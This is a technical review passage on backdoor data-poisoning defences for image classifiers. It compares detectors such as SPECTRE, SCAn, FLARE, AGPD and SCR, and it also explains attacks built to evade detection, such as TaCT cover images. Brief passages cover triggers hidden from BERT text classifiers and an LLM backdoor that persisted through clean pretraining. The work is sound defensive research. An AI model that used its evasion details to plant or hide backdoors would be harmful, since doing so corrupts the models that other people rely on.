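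A defender should want the first model to be easy to backdoor. If its settings make it harder to backdoor than the final model, the detector may find nothing and the final model may still learn the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that longer training and larger models help a network memorise unusual examples, and with them a backdoor. A detector that uses activations should therefore benefit from a fully trained first model. Consistent with this, Tran and colleagues found that more poison tended to remain after removal when the backdoor was weakly learned. Full training can make detection harder for methods that use the loss. Networks usually learn poisoned examples sooner than clean ones, but Zhao and Wressnegger found that by the end of training some clean examples had a loss just as low.

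### Which activations to compare

Most detectors of this kind read the last hidden layer, but poisoned and clean examples are not always separate there. *SEEP* (2024), which describes a defence for text classifiers, plots the last layer of the language model BERT. When the trigger was a sentence structure or a pattern of word substitutions, the poisoned texts lay among the clean ones, so the method could not catch most of them without also flagging many clean texts.

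The defender must also decide whether to compare all examples with one another or only those that share a label. Comparing within a label removes the large differences between classes, and it usually makes the poison less rare. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write $\alpha$ for the poisoning rate in the whole dataset and $\beta$ for the rate within a class. If the attack has one target class and the clean examples are spread evenly over $C$ classes, then

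$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)/C}.$$

With 1% of the dataset poisoned, $\beta$, the poisoned share of the target class, is about 9% for ten classes, 50% for 100 and 91% for 1,000. A rule that treats the smaller group as the poisoned one is useless at 50% and removes the clean group at 91%. Attackers can also spread the poison evenly over all classes as targets, which keeps its share of each class at 1%.

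### A clean reference set

The defender can use trusted examples to control the FPR. To aim for 5%, the defender can score the trusted examples and set the threshold so that 5% of them lie above it. Larger trusted sets give more precise control. With 2,000 trusted images, random variation would usually put the true FPR between 4% and 6%. With 250, only 12 or 13 images lie above the threshold, and the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. This method also assumes that the trusted images resemble the clean part of the training set, so photographs from a different camera might give a misleading threshold.

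Some detectors use the reference set to train a model. In *confusion training*, the detector that Qi and colleagues designed, the defender trains on trusted images with random wrong labels, so that the network can no longer classify images by their ordinary features but keeps the backdoor. The trusted images don't need correct labels, because the first model's predictions are good enough to use instead. With 2,000 trusted images, the FPR on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.5%. With 250, it ranged from 2% to 21% depending on the attack, and for one attack the TPR fell from 96% to 84%. The final models still had an accuracy of at least 91.7%.

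HARVEY and *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) do not use a reference set. Both make a rough first split using the untrusted data itself and then refine it. The defender doesn't have to collect trusted data, but has no independent check on the first split.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose that 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It removes 475 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones, and leaves 25 poisoned images behind. Only 16% of the removed images are poisoned. In general, the poisoned share of what a detector removes is

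$$\frac{\alpha\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\alpha\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, only 5% of the images the same detector removes would actually be poisoned. If there is no attack, it discards 2,500 clean images without removing any poisoned ones. Most datasets are presumably not poisoned, so this is the outcome a defender would see most often.

Qi and colleagues measured this harm by running several detectors on clean data and retraining. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of 39,211 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. STRIP, one of the detectors in the table, flags images whose predicted class hardly changes when the defender perturbs them.

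| Detector | How it decides how much to remove | CIFAR-10: removed | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | GTSRB: removed | GTSRB: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 94.1% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Spectral signatures | fixed quota in every class | 15.0% | 91.3% | 39.1% | 94.8% |
| SPECTRE | fixed quota in the more suspicious half of the classes | 7.5% | 92.0% | 3.1% | 95.9% |
| STRIP | target FPR of 10% | 10.3% | 92.8% | 11.0% | 96.2% |
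| Activation clustering | clusters below 35% of their class | 3.5% | 91.6% | 7.1% | 95.3% |

A fixed quota wastes the most clean data. Spectral signatures discarded 7,500 CIFAR-10 images, all of them clean. GTSRB has many small classes, so the same rule removed more than a third of its data, even though Qi and colleagues capped removal at half of each class. In their tests with real attacks, they based the quota on the true number of poisoned images, which a defender would not know.

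A defender can set a target false positive rate (FPR) without estimating the amount of poison. STRIP stayed close to its target, with an FPR between 9.5% and 11.6% in all of these experiments, but it removes that much clean data whether or not there is an attack. Cluster rules can remove nothing from a clean class, but when they are wrong, they remove a whole group of similar images at once.

HARVEY has a natural cut-off. It measures each example with a loss that simplifies to $C(1-p)$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the probability the backdoored first model gives to the example's label. The loss lies between 0 and $C$, so Zhao and Wressnegger cut at $C/2$, which makes an example suspicious if $p$ is above one half. After a further step that put some clean images back, the method caught between 98.5% and 100% of the poison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Between 56% and 75% of the removed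 images were poisoned.

DBD, by comparison, always treats half of the dataset as suspicious. When 10% of the dataset is poisoned, at most a fifth of that half can be poisoned. On average, the half that DBD selected contained only 60% of the poisoned images, whereas a random half would contain 50%.

### Discard, relabel or down-weight

Deleting the flagged examples is the simplest response, and it does little harm on large, repetitive datasets. But average accuracy depends on which images are removed as well as how many. In the table above, activation clustering removed a third as many CIFAR-10 images as STRIP but reduced accuracy about twice as much. It removed 3.5% of the images, or 1,750, which is how many a cluster just under the 35% limit would contain in one class. Losing a third of one class, all similar-looking images, probably did more damage than losing a tenth of the data spread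 across all ten classes.

Rare but valid examples are especially at risk of being removed because, like poison, they form a small group that differs from the rest of its class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed a related effect without filtering out suspected poison. They cut the cat class in CIFAR-10 to 500 images and trained with the settings that best resisted backdoors. Accuracy on cats fell, because those settings make it harder for a network to learn from small groups of unusual examples, including the few remaining cats. Average accuracy can hide such losses. If a class makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, the average drops by only half a percentage point.

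A defender can discard only the labels of flagged images and keep the images for semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled examples. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained HARVEY's final model this way, the attack success rate fell from about 0.6–1.2% to at most 0.5% for four attacks, and accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +0.8 percentage points. Training took six times as long, and they concluded that the small gain did not justify the extra time. It might do so with a less precise detector, because more of the flagged images would be clean.

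Pu and colleagues train a model on the images they consider clean, relabel the flagged images, and then fine-tune the model on both groups. As in the repair by Chen and colleagues, this teaches the network to ignore the trigger. It also returns clean images flagged by mistake to the training set, but relabelling can introduce new errors if the new labels are wrong.

Down-weighting keeps each flagged example but multiplies its loss by a number below 1. Clean examples flagged by mistake still contribute to training, but so do poisoned ones, which makes down-weighting less safe than removal. With a weight of 0.1, 500 poisoned images contribute as much to the total loss as 50 at full weight, which is enough for some attacks to succeed.

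### How much surviving poison is too much?

The answer differs greatly between attacks. From the results Qi and colleagues report, we can estimate how many poisoned images each detector missed and compare this with the ASR after retraining. *Blend* mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, *WaNet* warps the picture slightly, and *Adap-Patch* uses patches and adds triggered images with correct labels to confuse detectors. Rows for the same attack come from different detectors, and all figures are averages of three runs.

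| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Left after filtering | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, GTSRB | 392 | 5 | 14.6% |
| Blend, GTSRB | 392 | 17 | 71.8% |
| Blend, GTSRB | 392 | 18 | 37.0% |
| Blend, GTSRB | 392 | 25 | 72.9% |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 150 | 33 | 1.1% |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 150 | 52 | 98.5% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 320 | 3.6% |

The 25 images that survive in the worked example would therefore be harmless with WaNet but enough for Blend to succeed in most attempts on GTSRB. WaNet needs far more poison, and Qi and colleagues did not test it with less than 2% of the dataset poisoned because the attack stopped working. This is why a high TPR can be misleading. Filtering out 94% of the Blend images on GTSRB left a dangerous model, while filtering out 87% of the WaNet images left a fairly safe one.

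Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured such differences by varying the amount of poison in CIFAR-10 until the backdoor reached half its maximum success. This took three images with the large patch, nine with a strong clean-label attack, 97 with a single pixel and 128 with a pattern that changed its size and position. They chose the large patch as a lower limit, and argue that an attacker able to add it to an input could fool an ordinary network without poisoning it.

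The number of poisoned images that survive filtering doesn't fully determine the outcome either. For Blend, 17 survivors in one case and 18 in another led to very different results, possibly because some poisoned examples do more than others to implant a backdoor. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) counts how often a network forgets each poisoned example during training, which means it stops classifying the example as the attacker wants after having done so. Frequently forgotten examples contributed most to the attack. This could make filtering less effective, since the examples that a network finds hardest to learn may also be the ones a detector is most likely to miss.

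A filter does not have to catch every poisoned example, however. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, statistically, training a classifier that resists a backdoor and filtering out enough of the poisoned examples are nearly equivalent problems. When a filter does remove every poisoned example, retraining works as expected. *IBD-PSC* (2024) applies its detector, designed for screening inputs, to training data as well. The detector caught all the poisoned examples with an FPR close to zero, and the retrained CIFAR-10 models had an ASR below 0.5% for the three attacks tested.

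### Retrain, fine-tune or unlearn

Retraining from scratch guarantees that the removed examples have no influence on the final model, but it cannot undo the influence of any poisoned examples that remain. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by poisoning 500 CIFAR-10 images with the *BadNets* attack and simulating a defender who had found only some of them. Retraining without the known images made no difference until the defender had found more than 80% of them, so around 100 remaining images were enough to keep the backdoor working.

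Fine-tuning the first model on the filtered data takes less compute, but that model already contains the backdoor. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned every layer for a quarter of the original training steps, the backdoor survived unless they had found most of the poisoned data. Even ordinary training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a backdoor in a language model persisted when pretraining continued on clean text.

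Unlearning methods alter a trained model to cancel the effect of particular examples. One of them, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the parameters that affect the loss much more strongly on the known poisoned examples than on the rest of the data. In tests by Goel and colleagues, this removed the backdoor when the defender had found only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, and it took less than 4% of the time needed to retrain. Retraining can't remove the backdoor in this case, because it only leaves out the poisoned images the defender has found and still trains on the rest.

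The method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It was also sensitive to its settings, and it failed completely when an attacker had instead swapped labels between two classes. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters had an outsized influence on the poisoned images but not on those with swapped labels, which probably explains the difference. Their test also favoured the method, because the 50 known images were a random sample of the poison, whereas a real detector finds the most conspicuous examples, which may not be typical.

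### A different architecture for the final model

Retraining also makes it possible to switch architectures. Qi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They cleaned the data with a ResNet-18 and then trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with more than ten times as many parameters. Accuracy rose from about 67% to about 81%, and the ASR was zero for all three attacks. Cleaning with a small model adds little to the compute needed to train such a large one.

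The filter caught at least 99.5% of the poison in these experiments, so they don't show what happens when more of it survives. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results, the amount of poison a backdoor needs depends on the model and its training settings, so a number of surviving images that is harmless to a small network might be enough to backdoor a larger one. Defenders who use a small model for cleaning should therefore test the large one too.

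### Extra training runs and settings

The basic pipeline trains two models instead of one, and exclusionary reclassification adds a third. Confusion training repeats the first stage six times, but on smaller and smaller parts of the data, so it takes about twice as much computation as training a single first model. Other defences need more computation. In their review of defence requirements, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that DBD slows training by a factor of 3 to 12, and that RAB, which offers a mathematical guarantee against small triggers, needs 1,000 models.

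Nearly all defences also have settings of their own. Anti-backdoor learning, which isolates examples the network learns suspiciously fast, needs a loss threshold, the share of examples to isolate and the point where the early phase of training ends and the late phase begins. Another method, based on clustering, needs an estimate of the poisoning rate. These settings are harder to tune than ordinary hyperparameters, because the developer can't measure the TPR or the ASR without knowing the attack. Choosing the values with the best accuracy on held-out data, as is usual for hyperparameters, may even favour those that leave the backdoor in place.

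For unlearning, Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the settings with the highest average of accuracy on held-out data and the share of known poisoned examples whose predicted class changes. A defender who has no known poisoned examples could instead plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the dataset and check whether the pipeline removes it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a planted trigger in this way to choose ordinary training settings, and propose extending the search to defence settings. The search takes a lot of compute, as their two rounds trained 99 and 360 models. The planted trigger must also be about as hard to find as a real one, because settings that catch a large patch may miss a faint pattern.

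## How do later detectors read hidden activations?

Spectral signatures searches for poison along the direction in which a class's activations vary most, so it fails if the backdoor shifts them in a different direction. Activation clustering can fail similarly, by splitting a class along some harmless difference. Later detectors still train a first model on the untrusted data and record its hidden activations, but most also try to estimate how clean examples vary and discount that variation before looking for poison.

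### SPECTRE: rescaling by the clean variation

On CIFAR-10, Hayase and colleagues found that clean activations often vary little along the direction that separates them from poisoned ones. Their detector, SPECTRE, whitens the activations, meaning it rescales them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction.

A two-dimensional example shows why it helps. Suppose the clean activations of a class centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class, have the same spread and centre on (0, 6). The gap between the two centres adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 36 \approx 1.7$ to the vertical variance, by the formula given earlier for a mixture of two groups.

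| Activations | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Direction of greatest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 2.7 | horizontal |
| Divided by the clean standard deviations | 1 | 2.7 | vertical |
| Divided by the standard deviations of the whole class | 1 | 1 | none |

Spectral signatures would score the original points by their horizontal position, which is unrelated to the poison. After whitening with the clean standard deviations, the points vary most in the vertical direction, and the poisoned examples lie six standard deviations from the clean centre.

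The last row shows why the defender must not use the spread of the whole class. The poison contributes to that spread, so dividing by it cancels the signal. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimate of the clean mean and covariance, which a small share of poison barely changes. In a test with 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the detector caught none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust one.

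For one class, the steps are as follows.

1. Project the activations onto the $k$ directions of greatest variance.
2. Robustly estimate the clean mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$.
3. Whiten each projected vector $h$ by computing $\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu)$.
4. Give each example an outlier score.
5. Remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples, starting with the highest scores.

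The projection is necessary because robust estimation needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the length of the vector and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share. With $d = 4{,}096$, that is billions of images, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. No single $k$ works for every attack. The number of directions had to be at most 55 for one clean-label attack and at least 85 for a weak attack with two trigger pixels. SPECTRE therefore tries many values and keeps the one that produces the highest average outlier score. It also compares this average across classes to find the target, which worked for every attack with an ASR above 33%.

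The outlier score itself is a compromise between two simpler ones. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance of the whitened examples and $I$ the identity matrix. The score is

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^{\top} Q\,\tilde h}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally and $\tau$ is the squared length of the vector divided by $k$. When $\alpha$ is very large, only the widest direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which in the two-dimensional example gives the vertical direction $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of the horizontal one. Neither extreme is reliable. Using only the widest direction left 118 of 500 poisoned images in place in one test, and using only the length left 22 of 62 in another. Using $\alpha = 4$ left 0 in the first test and 5 in the second.

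SPECTRE did much better than the 2018 methods in these tests. In one, the attacker split 500 images into two groups, marked each group with a different pixel and used both pixels together at test time. The ASR was 98.7% without a defence, 91.4% after spectral signatures, 90.1% after activation clustering and zero after SPECTRE. With 125 images and a single pixel, spectral signatures raised the ASR from 62.7% to 83.4% because the method removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

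*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested SPECTRE after giving it the target class and the number of poisoned images. SPECTRE caught 86% of the poison on CIFAR-10, averaged over twelve attacks, but only 66% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes of 500 images. It probably did worse on Tiny ImageNet because poisoned images made up so much of the target class. A robust estimator treats the majority as clean, but when *BadNets* poisoned 1% of Tiny ImageNet, the target class contained about 1,000 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. The reported rates imply that SPECTRE removed about half of the poisoned images and nearly all of the clean ones.

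### SCAn: one group or two?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, asked why poisoned activations stand out. They put a trigger on 200 traffic signs from one class and mislabelled them as another, the target class. The trained network then assigned the target class to 98.7% of random pictures that had the trigger but belonged to no class of sign. Evidently, the trigger alone determined the activations.

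Their attack, TaCT, removes this advantage. The attacker mislabels triggered images from one source class as before, but also adds *cover images*, which carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. The network must now learn that the trigger matters only on the source class, so the activations also depend on the rest of the image. With 2% of the dataset mislabelled and 0.1% used as cover, the attack worked on 97% of source-class images and 12.1% of images from other classes. The poisoned and clean activations overlapped when plotted in two dimensions, and activation clustering could not reliably tell the target class from the rest.

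Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn, assumes that an activation vector is the sum of two parts, $r = \mu_t + e$. The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for every example of class $t$, and the variation $e$ follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, $\mu_t$ would represent the person and $e$ the pose, lighting or smile. SCAn can therefore use information from all classes to estimate how much the clean examples in a suspicious class should vary.

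SCAn first estimates $S_e$, the covariance of the variation, from a clean reference set of 1% to 10% of the size of the training set. It then fits two descriptions to each class of the untrusted data. One has a single centre, and the other has two centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with the same covariance around each. To fit the second description, the algorithm divides the examples into two groups at random, estimates the centres, and reassigns each example according to its position along

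$$v = S_e^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

It repeats this until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio test then measures how much more probable the activations are with two centres than with one. Much like whitening in SPECTRE, the factor $S_e^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions in which clean examples vary a lot.

SCAn remains accurate against most attacks when much of the data is poisoned. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested it against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly with 10% of the dataset poisoned. SCAn caught at least 87% of the poison in nine of them, including all of it for TaCT, with an FPR of at most 1.2%. It caught none in the other three. Two of these were *all-to-all* attacks, which give triggered images of each class the label of the next class, so every class is a target and none stands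 out.

At lower poisoning rates, mostly 1% or 5%, Yang and colleagues found that SCAn failed to identify the target class for seven of their twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including TaCT with 2% of the dataset poisoned. The assumption of shared variation may also suit CIFAR-10 poorly, because classes such as frogs and lorries have less variation in common than different people's faces, which can all smile in the same way.

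### Beatrix: unusual combinations

Some attacks use a different trigger for every image, so the poisoned examples need not share a simple shift in their activations. *The “Beatrix” Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a detector for these attacks that examines how activations occur together. The detector uses the Gram matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of activations $i$ and $j$, summed over the positions in the image.

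Beatrix uses clean examples of each class to learn the normal values for products of two neurons' activations, and for higher-order versions of these products. It then flags examples that deviate too far. This can catch a poisoned example even when each neuron's activation is normal separately. Suppose clean examples of a class activate either neuron A or neuron B, with values such as (5, 0) and (0, 5). A poisoned example with values (5, 5) has a normal value for each neuron, but the product of the two values is 25, whereas it is 0 for every clean example.

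Later results for Beatrix vary widely. Yuan and colleagues gave it ten clean images per class and found an average TPR of 24% on CIFAR-10. It caught less than 1% of the poison for WaNet and for Input-Aware, another attack whose trigger varies between images. With a VGG network instead of a ResNet, the average rose to 45%. Yang and colleagues used 30 clean images per class and lower poisoning rates, and reported an average of 81%, with 58% for WaNet. On CIFAR-100 the average was only 37%. Beatrix's performance therefore depends heavily on the network, the reference set or both, and it has no clear advantage on the attacks that motivated it.

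### Nearest neighbours and poisoning without a trigger

All of these methods need a group of poisoned examples with something in common. The targeted attack of Shafahi and colleagues can use a single image, such as the altered dog whose activations nearly match those of a fish. One image doesn't form a second cluster, and it barely affects the variance of its class.

What gives this image away is its surroundings, because its neighbours in activation space are fish. Deep $k$-nearest-neighbour filtering uses this directly:

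1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record each example's activations.
2. For each example, find the $k$ closest others from the whole dataset, whatever their labels.
3. Remove the example if its own label is not the most common one among them.

The method needs neither a clean reference set nor an estimate of the poisoning rate, but the defender has to choose $k$. Suppose $m$ altered dogs lie close together among the fish. Each then has $m-1$ neighbours labelled "dog", and the fish outnumber these only if $k$ is at least $2m-1$. One neighbour is enough for a single poisoned image, but $k$ would have to be about 99 for the roughly 50 images that Shafahi and colleagues needed when they retrained every layer. With $k$ that large, a clean class with only 40 examples could be outvoted and disappear from the dataset.

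The same calculation explains why the filter is a poor defence against backdoors. If 500 triggered images form a tight group, nearly all of each image's nearest neighbours are other triggered images with the same wrong label, so the filter keeps them unless $k$ is close to 1,000.

Retraining every layer may also weaken the filter. As the network learns to label the altered picture "dog", the picture's activations can move away from the fish's and towards those of other dogs. The picture would then be harder to detect, but also less useful for changing how the network classifies the fish.

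### FLARE: the rarest activations in every layer

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) questioned the habit of reading a single layer. They compared ordinary attacks, which have one target class, with all-to-all attacks and with *untargeted* backdoors, in which each triggered image has a random wrong label. In an all-to-all attack with the *BadNets* patch, poisoned and clean images were separate in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones. This makes sense because the network needs to recognise both the trigger and the object to choose the label, so the last layers still have to represent the object.

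FLARE therefore collects one number from every feature map, the grid of values that a convolutional filter produces as it passes over an image. Networks with batch normalisation already store the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each map. FLARE uses them to compute how common each value $a$ in the map would be under a normal distribution,

$$p(a)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

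and keeps the smallest result. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square in the exponent.) The smallest $p(a)$ belongs to the most unusual activation in the map, whether that activation is very high or very low. The numbers from all maps and layers together form a long vector for each image.

FLARE next shortens these vectors and clusters the whole dataset without separating it by label. It uses HDBSCAN, which builds clusters at increasing levels of density. The density $\lambda$ is the inverse of a distance. At a low $\lambda$, points far apart can belong to the same cluster, and as $\lambda$ rises, loose clusters break up. Hou and colleagues define a cluster's stability as the $\lambda$ at which it splits minus the $\lambda$ at which it first appears. A cluster that forms at a distance of 2 ($\lambda = 0.5$) and breaks up at a distance of 0.5 ($\lambda = 2$) has a stability of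 $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$.

FLARE divides the dataset into two clusters and removes the more stable one, because poisoned images share a trigger and so should form a compact group, while clean images are more diverse. Clean classes can also be compact, particularly in the late layers, which separate the classes from one another. FLARE therefore drops layers one at a time, starting with the last, until the larger cluster's stability exceeds a set threshold. In one test, this step reduced the false positive rate from 20% to zero.

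With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FLARE caught at least 95% of the poison in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% in the other, an untargeted version of WaNet. Its FPR was never above 0.3%, and it needed no clean images. Confusion training, the detector by Qi and colleagues, caught at most 16% of the poison in any all-to-all or untargeted attack. FLARE's clustering took three minutes, while training the network took 23. Its results were steady with a stability threshold between 0.01 and 0.03, but at 0.04 the FPR for one clean-label attack jumped from zero to 34%.

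Yang and colleagues obtained much worse results. FLARE's average TPR on CIFAR-10 was 41%, and for *BadNets* at a poisoning rate of 1% it was 7%. In three of the failures on CIFAR-10, FLARE flagged almost no poison but 9% to 10% of the clean images, or roughly one class. The FPR in several failures was also about the size of one class on CIFAR-100 (1%) and Tiny ImageNet (0.5%), so FLARE had apparently mistaken a compact clean class for the poison. Hou and colleagues tested five attacks at rates down to 2% without seeing this problem, so the lower poisoning rate may not be the only cause.

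### AGPD: the direction of the gradient

Yuan and colleagues' detector, AGPD, measures how a small change to the activations would affect the output. Let $z_y$ be the network's raw score for an example's label $y$, before conversion to a probability. The *activation gradient* is the derivative of $z_y$ with respect to a layer's activations, averaged over the positions in each feature map. This vector points in the direction of activation change that would raise the score fastest.

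The idea is that a backdoored network assigns the same label to ordinary bird images and to aeroplane images with a trigger, but computes it differently for each. Their activations may end up close together while their gradients still point in different directions. The comparison has to use layers before the last hidden one, because if the score is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations, its gradient at that layer is just the class's weights, which are the same for every example.

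For each class, AGPD takes one trusted example as a reference and finds the example $x_{\text{far}}$ whose gradient makes the largest angle with the reference's. Let $c_0(x)$ and $c_{\text{far}}(x)$ be the cosines of the angles between the gradient of $x$ and these two gradients. The dispersion of the class is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_0(x_i)-c_{\text{far}}(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

If all the gradients point the same way, both cosines are close to 1 and $\rho$ is close to 0. If the clean gradients point one way and the poisoned ones point at right angles to them, each difference is 1 or −1, and $\rho$ is 1. AGPD treats a class as a target if its dispersion $\rho$ is far above the median for all classes, using the layer with the clearest outlier. When every class is a target, none is an outlier, so AGPD also uses a fixed threshold of 0.3.

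To find the poisoned examples within a target class, AGPD computes how close each one is to the reference:

$$s(x)=\frac{1-c_{\text{far}}(x)}{\big(1-c_{\text{far}}(x)\big)+\big(1-c_0(x)\big)}.$$

This score is 1 for a gradient parallel to the reference and 0 for one parallel to that of $x_{\text{far}}$. AGPD removes the examples that score below 0.05, finds a new farthest example among the rest, and repeats until the class is empty. It then returns to the round around which the distribution of scores changed least. Most of the poison should be gone by then, and further rounds would remove clean examples.

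On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, AGPD caught an average of 96.7% and 99.9% of the poisoned images, respectively, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. It caught more than 97% in both all-to-all attacks. Ten clean images per class were enough, and even with one it caught over 90% of the poisoned images for many attacks. Yuan and colleagues compared silhouette scores for gradients and activations, and gradients scored higher in all eight attacks they examined. For TaCT, the score was 0.38 with activations and 0.52 with gradients, but for Input-Aware the two scores were nearly the same.

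They also tried to defeat their own detector, AGPD, by blending a faint trigger into correctly labelled images of the target class. One version of the attack succeeded 51% of the time, and AGPD found none of its poisoned images. When they used the 200 farthest examples instead of the single farthest, AGPD found 99.5% of the poisoned images but also discarded 11% of the clean data.

Most of these tests used a poisoning rate of 10%. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, AGPD caught at least 95% of the poison in seven of the eight dirty-label attacks, but none in three of the four clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-100, its average true positive rate fell to 43%. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught most of the poison in six attacks, but wrongly flagged about 35% of the clean data in four of those six.

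### SCR: subtracting what clean examples can explain

SCR, the detector of Yang and colleagues, gives each example its own clean baseline. A class average would be a poor baseline for a flying bird if most birds in the class are sitting. SCR instead combines trusted examples of the same class into the closest possible imitation of the example under inspection. For an activation vector $h_i$ and trusted vectors $h^r_j$, it chooses weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that minimise

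$$\Big\|h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h^r_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^2,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1.$$

The last term discourages reliance on a few trusted examples. The residual $r_i$ is what remains of $h_i$ after subtracting the imitation.

Suppose the trusted vectors are (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and we ignore the last term. Two poisoned examples have the vectors (1, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 3). The closest mixtures are (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), so both residuals are (0, 0, 3). The subtraction has removed the difference between the two examples and left the part they share. A clean example at (1, 1, 0) has a residual of zero.

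Clean examples can also have large residuals if the trusted set contains nothing like them, so SCR looks for a shift that many residuals of a class share. It models the residuals of each class as a mixture of two groups with equal spread, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown vector $u_c$, and estimates $u_c$ and the size of each group. It inspects only classes where the length of $u_c$ exceeds the median across all classes by more than ten times the median absolute deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the median. Within such a class, each example's score is the length of its residual along $u_c$. SCR sets the threshold by scoring the trusted examples in the same way, excluding each one from the set used to imitate it.

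Yang and colleagues tested these choices by replacing them one at a time. With the class average as the baseline, the average TPR fell from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. With the single nearest trusted example, average TPR fell to 18% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two datasets. Scoring by the size of the residual rather than its length along $u_c$ reduced average TPR to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100. When SCR inspected every class, it flagged 47% to 63% of clean images.

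### SCR against eight other detectors

The comparison covers twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, all with an ASR above 80% before filtering. The first model was a ResNet-18, and detectors that use clean images received 30 per class. Besides the methods already described, Yang and colleagues tested PSBD, which measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and SAM-Beatrix, which applies Beatrix after a form of training that strengthens a backdoor's traces. The table gives the average TPR and FPR.

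| Detector | CIFAR-10: TPR / FPR | CIFAR-100: TPR / FPR | Tiny ImageNet: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
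| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |

SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in all 30 tests, while each of the other methods fell below 80% for at least one attack on every dataset. The other methods' averages often combine near-perfect results with complete failures. Confusion training, for instance, caught at least 99% of the poison in seven of the nine attacks on Tiny ImageNet and none in an eighth. SPECTRE's average FPR on CIFAR-10 is probably too high because of a misplaced decimal point. The paper gives 32.9% for one attack, but the number of images SPECTRE was set to remove implies 3.29%, which would lower the average to 0.6%.

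FLARE and AGPD also had nearly perfect scores in the papers that introduced them, but both did far worse here. The lower poisoning rates explain some of the difference, but a detector's designers also know best how to set it up. SCR's scores may well fall when other researchers test it on new attacks.

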